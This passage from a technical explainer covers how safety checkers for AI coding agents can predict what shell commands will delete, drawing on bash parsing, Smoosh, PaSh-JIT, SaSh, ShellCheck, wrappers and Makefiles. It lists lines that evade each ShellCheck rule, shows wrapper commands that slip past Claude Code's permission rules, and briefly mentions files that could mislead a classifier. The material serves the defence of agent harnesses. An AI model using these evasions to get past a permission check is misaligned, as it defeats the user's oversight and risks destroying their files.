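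| Where it stores `c` | Entry 7 | Entry `X=b+2*3` |
| Value of `X` afterwards | 7 | None |
| Target of a later `rm -r "build$X"` | `build7` | `build` |

An earlier `declare` command determines the array's type, and a script can put that command inside an `if`. Chu's script chooses the type by checking whether the user gave any arguments. He points out that any computation could replace that check, including a simulation of an arbitrary computer program. To always build the right tree, a parser would have to predict the result of any such computation, which Turing proved impossible.

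Chu solves this in Oils by requiring quotes around text labels, as in `array['name']`, so the parser can treat any unquoted subscript as arithmetic. He notes that many programmers already write subscripts this way.

The argument is sound, but it depends on what counts as parsing. Bash recognises the line as an assignment in both cases and interprets the subscript only when the line runs. A checker can do the same by storing the subscript as uninterpreted text. The `!(rm notes.txt)` example contradicts Chu's claim that this is the only construct in bash that nobody can parse in advance. A new shell can avoid the problem by giving ambiguous text one fixed meaning, but a checker has to predict what bash will do.

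### How much this matters for one line

For most commands that agents run, the effect is small. Chu concedes that such obscure corners don't come up often, and in *Blog Roadmap, and Project Roadmap* (2016) he presents his own parser as proof that almost all of bash can be parsed. A single line is also easier than a script, because bash reads all of it before running any of it. Its division into commands depends only on the text and on settings that the checker can look up:

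- `bash -c` ignores aliases unless someone turns on `expand_aliases` or bash's POSIX mode. Running `alias` in the same shell lists the ones that exist.
- `shopt extglob` prints whether extended wildcards are on. Turning them on within the line has no effect on the rest of that line.

Agents also send commands of several lines, and there the order of reading and running has a practical consequence:

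```
rm -r build
mkdir build)
```

Bash deletes `build`, then reads the second line and reports a syntax error because of the stray parenthesis. An agent that sees the error could assume nothing ran. If the two commands had been on one line, separated by a semicolon, bash would have found the error first and deleted nothing.

### Smoosh, a formal model of the shell

Even a perfect parse of `rm -r "$OUT"` does not show what it will delete. To predict that, a tool needs an exact account of how the shell expands words and runs commands, but POSIX describes this only in prose. In the standard's shell-related parts, Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places where behaviour is "unspecified" and 17 where it is "undefined".

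Smoosh is a set of precise rules for the POSIX shell that also works as a shell. Each rule describes one small step, such as replacing a variable with its value or opening a file. The rules track the variables, functions, aliases, working directory, running jobs and last exit status. Smoosh can carry out the steps on a real machine or in a simulated one.

Most programming languages work out an expression by working out its parts. In the shell, expanding a word can require running a command, and running a command requires expanding its words. Smoosh's rules for command substitution show how this works for `rm -r "$(cat target.txt)/cache"`:

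1. The shell starts on the `rm` command and expands its words.
2. At `$(cat target.txt)`, it opens a pipe, a channel between processes, and starts a copy of itself that writes to the pipe.
3. The copy expands the words of `cat target.txt` and runs the command.
4. The original shell reads everything from the pipe, removes any line breaks at the end, and waits for the copy to finish.
5. It inserts the text into the unfinished word. If the file contains `build`, the word becomes `build/cache`.
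6. It runs `rm -r build/cache`.

A parser can find the `cat` command inside the `rm` command, but bash produces the path to delete only when it runs `cat` to read `target.txt`. If `target.txt` is empty, that path is `/cache`.

The order of steps can also differ between shells. The line `X=$(cat notes.txt) > notes.txt` has an assignment and a redirection but no program to run. Smoosh handles the redirection first, which empties the file before `cat` reads it, so `X` is empty. Greenberg and Blatt report that bash and ksh do the assignment first, so `X` holds the file's old contents. The file ends up empty in both cases.

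Smoosh's simulated mode isn't yet a predictor. It follows only one execution path through a script and can't run outside programs such as `rm`. It also records which files exist but not what they contain, so it couldn't work out the path stored in `target.txt`.

### Smoosh against seven other shells

Greenberg and Blatt ran three test suites. One is the official suite for POSIX. Another comes with Modernish, a library that detects faults in shells. They wrote the third themselves. The table gives the number of failed tests:

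| Shell | POSIX suite (418 tests) | Modernish (312 tests) | Own suite (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bash 4.4 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 3 | 42 |
| zsh | Couldn't run | 3 | 52 |
| mksh | 35 | 3 | 34 |
| ksh93 | 23 | 17 | 41 |
| yash | 22 | 1 | 43 |
| OSH, the POSIX-compatible part of Oils | Couldn't run | Couldn't run | 39, and 17 more hung or timed out |

The POSIX column is the best evidence that the rules are accurate, though Greenberg and Blatt admit that they adapted Smoosh to pass two outdated tests. Their own suite favours Smoosh because they used the suite during development, and some of its tests require an exact error message where POSIX allows any.

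Smoosh follows POSIX, so even with a perfect score it predicts the wrong result wherever bash departs from POSIX. It also lacks common bash features such as the `[[ ... ]]` test, because it uses dash's parser.

### Parsers in use

Different parsers accept different languages, and they respond differently to text outside those languages:

| Parser | Language | Response to text it can't parse |
|---|---|---|
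| tree-sitter-bash, made for text editors | An approximation of bash | Returns a tree anyway, with the faulty parts marked as errors |
| mvdan/sh, a library in the Go language | Bash, POSIX shell or mksh, as the caller chooses | By default, stops and reports the position |
| libdash, dash's own parser as a library | POSIX shell with dash's few additions | Reports a syntax error, or misreads bash features as ordinary words |
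| Morbig, a research parser | A large part of POSIX shell | Rejects the script |
| `bash -n` | The installed version of bash | Prints a syntax error |

Tree-sitter's tolerance of syntax errors suits editors, which need a tree while someone is still typing. But a checker that searches for `rm` in a tree with errors and ignores the error marks could miss a deletion in the part that didn't parse correctly.

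A misreading without an error is more dangerous. Consider this line:

```
[[ $a > b ]]
```

In bash, `[[ a > b ]]` compares two pieces of text and changes no files. Dash has no such test, so it treats `[[` as the name of a program and `> b` as a redirection. It empties `b` and then reports that it can't find the program. A checker that used libdash on a bash command would warn about a harmless comparison, and one that used a bash parser on a dash command would miss that `b` is emptied.

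The shell parser mvdan/sh has the problem Chu describes with array subscripts. It can't look up an array's type, so it treats the subscript as arithmetic and rejects `${a[my file]}`, which is valid if `a` is an associative array. Its documentation advises programmers to quote such keys.

`bash -n` reads a script with bash's real parser without running its commands. It prints only error messages, not a syntax tree, so a checker can't use it to find a command's targets. Because it doesn't run `shopt -s extglob`, it reports a syntax error if a later line contains a command like `rm !(keep.txt)`, even though the script is valid. Running `bash -O extglob -n` avoids this error by turning on `extglob` from the start.

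Morbig needs a whole script, while libdash can parse one line at a time, as the shell does. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues chose libdash partly for this reason in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, as their tool works while the script is running.

### The case for waiting

Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis argue in *Unix Shell Programming* (2021) that a tool analysing a script ahead of time, from its text alone, will be wrong if it assumes that variables and files won't change before the script runs and they do. If it instead allows for every possible change, its conclusions will be too vague to use. They propose just-in-time analysis, which waits until just before each command runs, when the values are known.

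Their evidence in 2021 was one speed test, in which a prototype sorted the words of a 3 GB file faster than bash on two rented machines. They also suggested that the same design could catch misuse of a command just before it happens, but didn't build this check.

PaSh-JIT, the just-in-time version of PaSh that Kallas and colleagues presented in 2022, showed that the design works on real scripts. Before the script starts, it marks each part that it might speed up by running it in parallel. The user's own shell then runs the script, and at each mark PaSh-JIT does the following:

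1. It saves the shell's state, including the variables, options and last exit status.
2. It expands the words of the next command or pipeline with the current values.
3. It tries to produce a parallel version.
4. It restores the state and runs the parallel version, or the original if step 2 or 3 failed.

In step 2, PaSh-JIT expands plain variables and tildes itself, but gives up on expansions with side effects, such as `${x=foo}` and command substitutions.

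On the POSIX suite, PaSh-JIT behaved like bash in 406 of 408 tests, and in the other two only the exit status for a failure differed. On 82 other scripts, its output and exit status were correct every time. On a machine with 64 processor cores, scripts ran on average 5.86 times as fast as in bash. These results show that a tool can step in before each command without disturbing the script, but not that it can recognise a dangerous command. Kallas and colleagues list safety monitoring as future work.

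A safety check would also need a different fallback from PaSh-JIT's. In the POSIX tests, PaSh-JIT produced a parallel version for only about a fifth of the parts it tried, and ran the original for the rest. Running the original only loses the speedup, but a safety check that ran every command it failed to analyse would provide little protection.

The delay is about 47 milliseconds per call. This is negligible for a single command, but it adds almost eight minutes to a loop with 10,000 steps.

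### The case for checking ahead

Lazarek and colleagues replied in 2025 that much can be done before a script starts. All three researchers behind the 2021 proposal co-wrote the reply, so the dispute is partly a change of emphasis within one group. Ahead-of-time analysis can find a bug on the last line before a days-long computation begins, and it can cover every possible run instead of only the current one.

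Besides simulating the shell and using command specifications, they propose describing what each line of a command's output can look like. They illustrate this with another faulty repair of the Steam script:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/
case $(lsb_release -a | grep '^desc' | cut -f 2) in
  Debian) SUFFIX=".config/steam" ;;
  *Linux) SUFFIX=".steam" ;;
esac
rm -fr $STEAMROOT$SUFFIX
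```

The script is supposed to find out which version of Linux is running and delete only a matching subfolder. The program `lsb_release -a` prints labelled lines, and `grep` should select the one labelled `Description`. But the pattern has a small `d`, and `grep` distinguishes small letters from capitals. In the notation of regular expressions, where `.*` stands for any text, the analyser compares two descriptions:

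```
lsb_release prints:  (Distributor ID|Description|Release|Codename):\t.*
grep lets through:   desc.*
```

No line fits both, so `grep` prints nothing, neither case applies and the script never sets `SUFFIX`. The analyser can detect this without running either program. The last line then deletes all of Steam's folder, or passes `/` to `rm` if the folder's path is empty. Lazarek and colleagues treat this as a recurrence of the original bug, although GNU's `rm` would refuse to delete a plain `/`.

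Descriptions can also carry information from one program to the next. The command `sed 's/^/0x/'` puts `0x` in front of each line. Its type is `∀α. α → 0xα`, which means that for input lines of any form α, the output lines have the form `0x` followed by α. Similarly, an analyser could work out that a pipeline produces only paths that begin with `/tmp/`, without knowing the rest of each path.

The 2025 paper presents worked examples and no measurements. According to the paper, the main difficulty is tracking the file system precisely enough without the number of possible cases becoming unmanageable, and some output will remain unpredictable. For those cases, it proposes monitoring the script as it runs. SaSh, a later analyser by the same authors, implements part of the plan.

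The two approaches have different strengths on the accidents and examples from earlier sections:

| Case | Analysis of the text beforehand | Check just before each command |
|---|---|---|
| Steam's script | Reports that the path can be empty, before the script starts | Finds `/bin`, `/home` and the rest among the arguments of `rm` |
| Test cleanup that reuses `dir` | Has to follow the variable through the loop | Finds the home directory as the target |
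| `make && rm *.o` | Can't list the files | Lists them after `make` has finished |

For a single command such as `rm -r "$OUT"`, a harness gets most of the benefit of both approaches, because it can analyse the text and look up the value of `OUT` just before the command runs. In a long script, checking each command only just before it runs can leave the work half done. If a script moves the old version of a website away and a check stops it before it installs the new one, the user's files are safe but the website is down. Analysing the script first reduces the chance of this, and checking again before each deletion covers values that couldn't be determined from the text.

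## What if the real targets are named in another program?

`make clean` usually deletes files, but its text contains no path and no `rm`. The deletion is in a project file called `Makefile`, which the program `make` reads. Many routine commands work this way, starting another program that does the actual work. How much a checker can find out depends on where the action and its targets are:

| Command | Where the action is | Where the targets are |
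|---|---|---|
| `sudo rm -r build` | In the command | In the command |
| `find . -name '*.tmp' -exec rm {} +` | In the command | On the disk |
| `make clean` | In a project file | In the same file and its variables |
| `python3 clean.py` | In a script in another language | In the script, or in data that it reads |
| `curl https://example.com/setup.sh \| sh` | On another machine | In the downloaded code |

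### Wrappers

A wrapper is a program that runs the command in its own arguments. `sudo` runs it as the administrator, `env` changes its environment, and `timeout` stops it after a set time. A checker can remove wrappers one at a time, but it has to remember what each one changes. Suppose that Ana's agent, working in `/home/ana/project`, proposes this command on Linux:

```
sudo env -C /srv/app timeout 30 rm -r build
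```

| Wrapper | What the checker records | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `sudo` | The command runs as the administrator | `env -C /srv/app timeout 30 rm -r build` |
| `env -C /srv/app` | The working directory is `/srv/app` | `timeout 30 rm -r build` |
| `timeout 30` | The deletion may stop partway | `rm -r build` |

The target is `/srv/app/build`. A checker that discarded the wrappers without recording the directory would predict `/home/ana/project/build`.

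The checker also needs a specification for each wrapper. In `sudo -u ana rm -r build`, the flag `-u` takes a user's name. Without this information, the checker would look for a program called `ana`.

`bash -c` and `sh -c` are wrappers too, but their argument is a new piece of shell text, which the checker has to parse and expand separately. The inner shell can have different variables:

```
export OUT=/srv/app/build
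sudo sh -c 'rm -rf "$OUT"/*'
```

With its default settings, `sudo` removes most of the user's variables, so `OUT` is empty in the inner shell. The pattern becomes `/*`, and `rm` runs as the administrator. Without `sh -c` and the single quotes, Ana's own shell would have filled in the correct path.

runok, an open-source permission checker for AI agents, removes `sudo`, `bash -c` and `xargs` in layers and applies its rules to the command inside. Its users list the wrappers in a settings file. Claude Code has a fixed list instead, which Anthropic documents. The list includes `timeout`, `nice` and `nohup`, but not programs such as `npx` and `devbox run`, which run a command in a project's own environment. If a user allows every command that begins with `devbox run`, the rule also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`.

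A checker can't remove a wrapper it has no specification for. It also can't inspect the inner command if the text doesn't exist yet, as in `bash -c "$(cat steps.txt)"` when an earlier part of the line creates `steps.txt`.

### `find -exec` and `xargs`

`find` searches a directory and can run a command on the results. In the example from the first table, `{}` marks where `find` inserts the names, and `+` puts many names into one call. A checker can list the targets in three steps:

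1. Read the text between `-exec` and `+`. It shows that `find` will pass its results to `rm`.
2. Put `-print0` in place of `-exec rm {} +`, and run the search in the same directory. `find` then prints the names and deletes nothing.
3. Treat each name as an operand of `rm`.

`-print0` has to go in the same position as the `-delete` it replaces, because `find` applies its conditions from left to right. `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` deletes everything in the current directory because it deletes each file before testing its name. A checker that removed `-delete` and added `-print0` at the end would list only the `.tmp` files.

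The method fails if the search itself depends on an unknown program:

```
find . -type f -exec ./is-old.sh {} \; -delete
```

Here `find` deletes each file for which `is-old.sh` succeeds. The checker can't list those files without running the script, which might change files itself.

`xargs` reads names from its input and adds them to a command. For `cat old.txt | xargs rm`, a checker can read `old.txt`, but it has to split the text by `xargs` rules, not shell rules. If the file contains the line `my notes.txt`, `rm` receives `my` and `notes.txt`. With `-0`, `xargs` splits only at null bytes, so names with spaces stay whole.

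Lazarek and colleagues report that SaSh warns about `xargs` splitting file names at spaces in `find ... | xargs -I{} rm {} \;`. The warning is wrong for this line because `-I{}` makes `xargs` take each input line as one argument. It would be right without that flag. The line also has a stray `\;` from the syntax of `find -exec`, which makes `rm` try to delete a file named `;`.

An empty list can be more dangerous than a badly split one. This command is supposed to delete untracked `.tmp` files:

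```
git ls-files -oz '*.tmp' | xargs -0 git clean -fd --
```

If `xargs` receives an empty list of file names for `git clean -fd --`, the GNU version still runs the command once, without any names, and Git deletes all untracked files that it isn't set to ignore. The `-r` flag prevents this. The Mac version doesn't run the command on an empty list.

When the input comes from a read-only command, the checker can run that command first and save its output. It has to stop if producing the input changes something, as in `./archive.sh | xargs rm`, where the script may move files before printing their names.

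### Finding the deletion in a Makefile

A Makefile consists of rules. Each has a name, the other rules that must run first, and a recipe, the shell commands to run. Ana's project has this one:

```
OUT ?= build

clean: stop
	@rm -rf $(OUT)/*
	$(MAKE) -C docs clean

stop:
	docker stop web
```

For `make clean`, a checker would work through the file as follows:

1. **Find the rule.** `clean` depends on `stop`, so `make` first runs `docker stop web`. The checker has to resolve which machine that container is on.
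2. **Replace the variables.** `$(OUT)` is a variable of `make`, which fills it in before the shell starts. Its value is `build`, unless the environment or the command line sets another.
3. **Read the recipe as shell commands.** The first line becomes `rm -rf build/*`, and the checker lists the matches. The `@` only prevents `make` from printing the line before running it.
4. **Follow the nested call.** `$(MAKE) -C docs clean` starts `make` again in the folder `docs`, so the checker repeats these steps for `docs/Makefile`.

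The checker has to stop here if `docs/Makefile` runs a Python script, or if a recipe gets a path from a program's output.

The `?=` in the first line can lead to an accident like Steam's. It sets `OUT` only if the variable doesn't exist, and an empty variable counts as existing. If the agent has run `export OUT=` in the same shell, the recipe becomes `rm -rf /*`. Makefiles have a second trap, because `make` normally starts a new shell for each line of a recipe:

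```
clean:
	cd build
	rm -rf *
```

The `cd` has no effect on the second line, so this rule deletes the project's visible files and folders instead of the contents of `build`.

A checker can also let `make` do most of this work. `make -n clean` prints the commands without running most of them. GNU notes that the output includes lines that begin with `@`. But GNU's manual lists exceptions: `make` still runs any line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, and any recipe that updates another Makefile included in this one. GNU explains that `make` has to run the nested call to pass `-n` on to it. This is harmless in Ana's project, where the nested `make` only prints its own commands. The following line would delete `docs/out` during the preview:

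```
	$(MAKE) -C docs clean && rm -rf docs/out
```

Even with `-n`, `make` also runs the commands inside `$(shell ...)` when it expands that function. A checker should search the Makefile for these cases before it relies on the preview.

### Package scripts and Git hooks

npm, the usual program for installing JavaScript packages, keeps a project's commands in a file called `package.json`. For `npm run clean`, a checker has to look up the entry `clean` and read it as a shell command. According to npm's *scripts*, npm runs it from the project's top folder, even if the user is in a subfolder, and passes it to `/bin/sh`, or to `cmd.exe` on Windows. With pnpm, an alternative to npm, the meaning of `pnpm clean` depends on the project. It runs the project's own `clean` script if there is one, and otherwise a built-in command.

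Git can start programs as well. A hook is a program that Git runs at a certain point in its work, for example to check the code before a commit. These commands can start more than their text shows:

| Command | What else can run |
|---|---|
| `npm run clean` | The scripts `preclean` and `postclean` |
| `npm install` | The project's scripts `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall` and `prepare`, among others |
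| `git commit` | The hooks `pre-commit`, `prepare-commit-msg`, `commit-msg` and `post-commit` |
| `git switch` | The hook `post-checkout` |
| `git push` | `pre-push` on this machine, and other hooks on the server |

According to Git's manual, Git looks for hooks in the repository's `hooks` folder unless `core.hooksPath` is set to another folder. Git ignores hooks that aren't marked as executable, so a checker only needs to read the executable hooks that the command would trigger. `git commit --no-verify` skips `pre-commit` and `commit-msg`, but not `prepare-commit-msg`. The checker usually can't read hooks on the server.

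Hooks can also make changing directory risky. Anthropic warns that Git could run hooks from the new directory, so Claude Code asks for approval before running `cd ../other && git status`, even though the command looks read-only.

### Scripts in other languages

To a shell parser, the code after `python3 -c` is a single string. A checker needs a Python parser to find the targets in it, and knowledge of what Python's functions do:

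| Python code | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|
| `shutil.rmtree('build')` | Deletes the folder `build` |
| `open('notes.txt', 'w')` | Empties `notes.txt` |
| `shutil.rmtree(os.environ['OUT'])` | Deletes the folder that `OUT` names, or fails if `OUT` doesn't exist |
| `shutil.rmtree(settings['cache'])` | Depends on how the script filled `settings` |

Searching for words such as "delete" or "remove" would miss the second row, which destroys a file's contents with the same function programs use to read files. Claude Code's rules for protecting files don't cover this case. Anthropic says they apply to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, but not to a Python script that opens files itself.

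A predictor may be unable to analyze even a shell script if another script produces its text. Lazarek and colleagues' SaSh follows `eval`, which runs text as a command, and `.`, which runs a file in the current shell, only when it can determine the whole argument.

### A script the agent has just written

Agents often write a script and run it straight away. If an agent creates `clean.py` and then runs `python3 clean.py`, the shell command looks harmless, but the script's text passed through the harness moments before. The harness can record which files the agent writes and recognise them in later commands. It can also read the script from disk just before the run, which catches any changes other programs have made since. If a single command both creates and runs the script, the file doesn't exist yet when the harness checks, so the harness has to take the text from the command.

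When a command runs a script, Anthropic instructs Claude Code's classifier to judge the script by its contents. Anthropic explains that edits inside the project skip the classifier, so the first check comes when the agent runs the file. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the text of new files, but not the output when the agent reads a file. So for a script that was in the project before the session, it normally has only the command, such as `python3 tools/clean.py`.

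Anthropic left file contents out of the classifier's input because a file could contain text that misleads the classifier. Adding every script would bring that risk back. A conventional parser doesn't have this weakness because it ignores comments, but it can't judge whether a deletion fits the user's request. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier catches dangerous scripts. The classifier's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions of all kinds.

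Having the program's text isn't always enough to predict what it will affect. A script of this kind reportedly caused the junction deletion of September 2026, and a checker would have had to know how Python treats Windows junctions to find the fault.

### Code from another machine

In `curl https://example.com/setup.sh | sh`, the shell starts running the script as it arrives. A checker can download the script first, read it, and then run the saved copy. Running the original command after the check would download the script again, and the server could send a newer version. If the script installs a compiled program, the checker has only machine code to examine, which is much harder to analyse than a script.

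Some commands run code that never reaches the user's machine, so the checker cannot read it. For example, `curl -X POST https://example.com/deploy` can make a server run a program that replaces a website. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks production deployments and commands that download and run code, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*.

### "Unknown" as a result

Turing's proof means no checker can work out the effects of every program, even when it has the program's full text. Most cleanup scripts are much simpler than the worst case, but a checker still has to return some result for programs it can't analyse.

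One honest answer is "unknown". It is most useful when the checker also reports what it did find. For Ana's `make clean`, the result might be:

```
Deletes:   4 items in /home/ana/project/build
Stops:     container web on this machine
Unknown:   docs/Makefile runs docs/reset.py
```

The agent can sometimes remove the uncertainty by naming the target in the command. Claude Code's classifier blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the conversation doesn't show the variable's value. Anthropic says the block clears when the user names the exact path or the agent writes the full path into the command. Similarly, instead of running a short script that deletes the `build` directory, an agent could run `rm -r build` directly. This doesn't work for a build with hundreds of steps, and if a checker asked about every use of `make` or `python3`, its user would soon stop paying attention to the questions.

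The other option is to run the command first in an isolated copy of the project. This works even for compiled programs, but it shows only what happens in one run, under the conditions in the copy. If `docs/reset.py` also deletes records from a remote database, the harness has to block the connection or ask Ana before the trial run.

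## What do linters and program analysers catch and miss?

A linter is a program that reads code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. The usual linter for shell scripts is ShellCheck. In their 2025 paper, Lazarek and colleagues found that about 65% of the top shell projects on GitHub with more than 1,000 lines of shell code use it. Their own analyser, SaSh, simulates a script instead of comparing it with patterns. SaSh found 115 of 116 known bugs in a test and ShellCheck found 42, but the choice of bugs makes it hard to know whether the gap would hold for others.

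### ShellCheck's rules about targets

ShellCheck parses a script and compares its commands with a long list of numbered rules. They range, according to ShellCheck's *README.md*, from beginners' syntax errors to pitfalls that may break a working script later. Five of them bear directly on a command's targets:

| Rule | Warns about | Triggers the rule | Escapes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2115 | A recursive deletion that reaches a system directory if a variable is empty | `rm -rf "$OUT/"*` | `P="$OUT/"; rm -rf "$P"*` |
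| SC2086 | A variable without quotes | `rm -r $1` | `sh -c "rm -r $1"` |
| SC2035 | A wildcard that can match a name beginning with a hyphen | `rm *` | `xargs rm < names.txt`, if a line in the file is `-rf` |
| SC2164 | A `cd` whose failure the script ignores | `cd build; rm -rf *` | `cd build && make; rm -rf *` |
| SC2114 | Deletion of a system directory | `rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` | `find /usr -delete` |

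Each line in the last column can do the same damage as the one to its left. In the second row, the double quotes keep the first shell from splitting the path, but `sh -c` starts a second shell that reads the path without quotes and splits it at any spaces. A line that one rule misses may still be flagged by another for a different reason. In the fourth row, `rm -rf *` triggers SC2035, but that rule's advice to write `./*` doesn't help if `cd` has failed.

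ShellCheck's *SC2164* explains that the rule ignores a `cd` on the left of `&&`. A `set -e` anywhere in the script also turns the rule off, even though it doesn't always stop the script when `cd` fails:

```
set -e
rm -r "$(cd build; pwd)"
```

Bash normally switches `set -e` off inside a command substitution, according to Wooledge Wiki's *Why doesn't set -e (or set -o errexit, or trap ERR) do what I expected?* In `rm -r "$(cd build; pwd)"`, for example, `cd` fails if `build` is missing, but `pwd` still runs and prints the current directory, which `rm` then deletes.

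The suggested corrections are mostly mechanical. The fix in ShellCheck's *SC2115* is to add `:?` to the variable, and the fix in *SC2086* is to add quotes, or to use an array if the programmer wants several arguments. An agent can apply such corrections without interrupting the user. Some need more care. According to ShellCheck, changing `*` to `./*` in a GNU `tar` command also puts `./` in front of the names in the archive, so `-- *` is safer there.

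Some useful ShellCheck checks are off by default. According to ShellCheck's documentation, the rule for variables that a script never assigns normally skips all-capital names, so it would miss a misspelling such as `$STEAMROTO`. Another optional rule covers command substitutions whose failure goes unnoticed. In ShellCheck's example, a command fails to print the location of a separate test system, so the script enters the real machine's `/etc` and overwrites its configuration. ShellCheck also doesn't follow files that a script loads with `source` unless the user lists them or adds a flag, according to its manual.

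Programmers can also switch rules off. Someone who means to delete a system directory, for example inside a test system, can silence SC2114 with a comment that ShellCheck suggests. In *tests*, Berger turned SC2164 back on for one project's test scripts but left SC2115 off.

### One slash in Steam's script

Steam's updater emptied the root directory because `STEAMROOT` was empty. A small rewrite keeps the bug but moves the slash from the `rm` command into the assignment:

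```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"
...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*
```

With an empty directory name, `rm` still receives everything that matches `/*`. Lazarek and colleagues compared the two tools on this version, the original and Valve's fix:

| Version | ShellCheck 0.11.0 | SaSh |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Warns | Warns |
| Slash moved into the assignment | Silent | Warns |
| Valve's fix, which tests for an empty value first | Warns | Silent |

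SC2115 checks for a slash next to a variable in an `rm` command. It therefore misses the rewrite, which has no such slash, and wrongly flags the fixed script, which still has one. A programmer can easily and safely silence the false warning by adding `:?`. Missing the rewrite is more serious because the script looks clean.

The rule's history shows the same weakness. ShellCheck's *CHANGELOG.md* (2025) dates SC2115 to March 2014, ten months before the Steam report, and describes it as detecting "some catastrophic" mistakes of this kind. But Lazarek and colleagues found that version 0.3.5, from November 2014, gave no relevant warning for Steam's script, apparently because the rule didn't yet cover that way of writing the path. The rule's page now uses Steam's line as its example.

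ShellCheck has analysed data flow as well as syntax since version 0.9.0, released in December 2022. This lets it follow values from one line to another, and existing rules are due to start using it gradually. SC2086 already does. If a script sets `subdir='example'` and then runs `cd ${subdir}`, ShellCheck omits the warning because the value contains no spaces or special characters. The results in the table come from a 2025 version that includes data-flow analysis, so the addition has not yet solved the problem for SC2115.

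### How SaSh simulates a script

SaSh uses symbolic execution. It goes through a script in simulation, with a symbol such as *x* in place of each value it doesn't know:

1. **Create a state.** The state holds the variables, functions, shell options, last exit status and a model of the files. It also holds the conditions under which a real run would have reached this point. Variables such as `HOME` start as unknowns.
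2. **Fork where the script branches.** At an `if` or `&&`, SaSh makes one copy of the state in which the command succeeded and another in which it failed.
3. **Expand the words.** SaSh keeps a known value as it is. It reduces an unknown one to a fixed beginning, a fixed end and a range for the number of words.
4. **Apply the command's specification** to the model of the files. For `rm`, the paths become "deleted".
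5. **Check for harm.** SaSh gives the conditions to a solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical formulas.

In Steam's script, the fork comes at the `&&` after `cd`:

| | State where `cd` succeeds | State where `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of `STEAMROOT` | *x*, the path of some directory | Empty |
| What `rm` deletes | `x/*` | `/*` |
| Can the deletion be harmless? | Yes, for many values of *x* | No |
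| Result | No warning | Warning |

The last two rows follow a general rule. Let *P* be the conditions for reaching the command and *A* the requirement that it avoid some kind of harm, such as deleting a critical path. SaSh warns in this case:

```
P can be true, but P ∧ A cannot
```

In the first column, *x* could be `/home`, which would make the deletion disastrous. SaSh gives no warning because other values of *x* make the command harmless.

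### Prefixes, suffixes and word counts

Step 3 discards most of a value because the full set of possible expansions is usually unlimited. What remains is enough to detect many dangerous splits:

| Text | Beginning | End | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/usr/$1` | `/usr/` | Unknown | One or more |
| `$1/usr` | Unknown | `/usr` | One or more |
| `"$1/usr"` | Unknown | `/usr` | One |
| `$((i+1))` | Unknown | Unknown | One |

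In the second row, a value of `$1` that ends in a space would make `/usr` a separate target. The quotes in the third row prevent this. SaSh treats a wildcard as one or more unknown names without looking at the disk, so it can warn about a deletion but can't list the files.

Its model of the files is equally simple. For each path, it records whether there is a file, a directory or a deleted item, and whether a command has read it. The list is flat, with no information about which folder contains which file. Consider two lines from the 2025 paper by Lazarek and colleagues:

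```
rm -r "$1"
cat "$1/config"
```

The second command must fail, because `rm` has deleted the folder that contained `config`. Detecting this requires knowing that one path lies inside the other, which a flat list doesn't record. SaSh is less precise here so that it can run faster.

### Looking at dangerous branches first

Steam's script has 83 explicit branching points between the assignment and the deletion. If each had two independent outcomes, there would be 2⁸³ (about 10²⁵) routes to the `rm` command. SaSh therefore takes several shortcuts.

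SaSh's largest simplification is to assume that a command succeeds unless the script branches on its result. This leaves far fewer execution paths to analyse, but it also means SaSh misses some accidents. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the semicolon creates no branch, so SaSh doesn't consider the case in which `cd` fails and `rm` runs in the original directory. ShellCheck warns about this line (SC2164), so running both tools catches more than running SaSh alone.

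SaSh also makes a quick first pass through the riskiest code. At each branch, it counts the destructive commands on either side and follows only the side with more of them:

```
if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi
```

Here the first pass, which may use at most a third of the time budget, follows the `rm` and ignores the `echo`. SaSh then explores both sides of each branch, goes through most loops three times, and merges states that no longer differ in anything it models. On the full Steam script, it reported the bug after 4.8 seconds.

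Lazarek and colleagues measured the effect of these shortcuts on the 116 known bugs:

| Version of SaSh | Bugs found within 1 second | Bugs found within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97 | 115 |
| Without the first pass | 98 | 111 |
| Without any of the shortcuts | 82 | 97 |

The first pass makes almost no difference to short scripts, but it matters for long ones.

### What the comparison measured

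The 116 bugs come from 61 real scripts and commands, which Lazarek and colleagues collected from web forums, GitHub and other public sources. They also rewrote 19 of the scripts so that the text changed but the behaviour didn't, and they tested the fixed version of each script:

| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck 0.11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Bugs found in the rewritten scripts, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |
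| Fixed bugs that still draw the old warning | 0 | 7 |

The researchers were generous to ShellCheck in the first row. They turned on all its optional rules and counted any related warning, even a vague one. For example, they counted a faulty test in an Ubuntu backup program as found, although ShellCheck only gave general advice against checking exit statuses through `$?`.

One MongoDB backup script distorts the count because a single mistake in it caused 18 separate bugs, all of which both tools found. The programmer had marked comments with `//`, as in C, instead of `#`. Of the other 98 bugs, ShellCheck found 24 and SaSh found 97. ShellCheck found at least one bug in 19 of 61 scripts, and SaSh did in 60.

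But the score of 115 is weak evidence of how SaSh would do on other scripts, because the researchers reviewed these same bugs to choose the eight kinds of misbehaviour it looks for. SaSh could not have detected a bug outside those eight kinds, which include deleting a critical path, splitting a path dangerously and overwriting unread data, but also endless loops and missing programs.

The rewritten scripts are even weaker evidence, because the researchers made them only from the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had found and changed the code to avoid its patterns. In the MongoDB script, for example, they stored `//` in a variable and used the variable instead. ShellCheck's score of zero shows that such changes can prevent it from detecting a bug, but doesn't measure how often ordinary programmers happen to write code that way.

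The third row records only whether a warning disappeared after someone fixed the bug. It doesn't count other false positives, or needless warnings. SaSh was also run on 119 correct scripts, but only to measure its speed. It finished 77 of them within a second and 110 within a minute, while three took more than an hour. It remains unknown how many needless warnings a user would see on ordinary scripts.

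### Seventy new bugs

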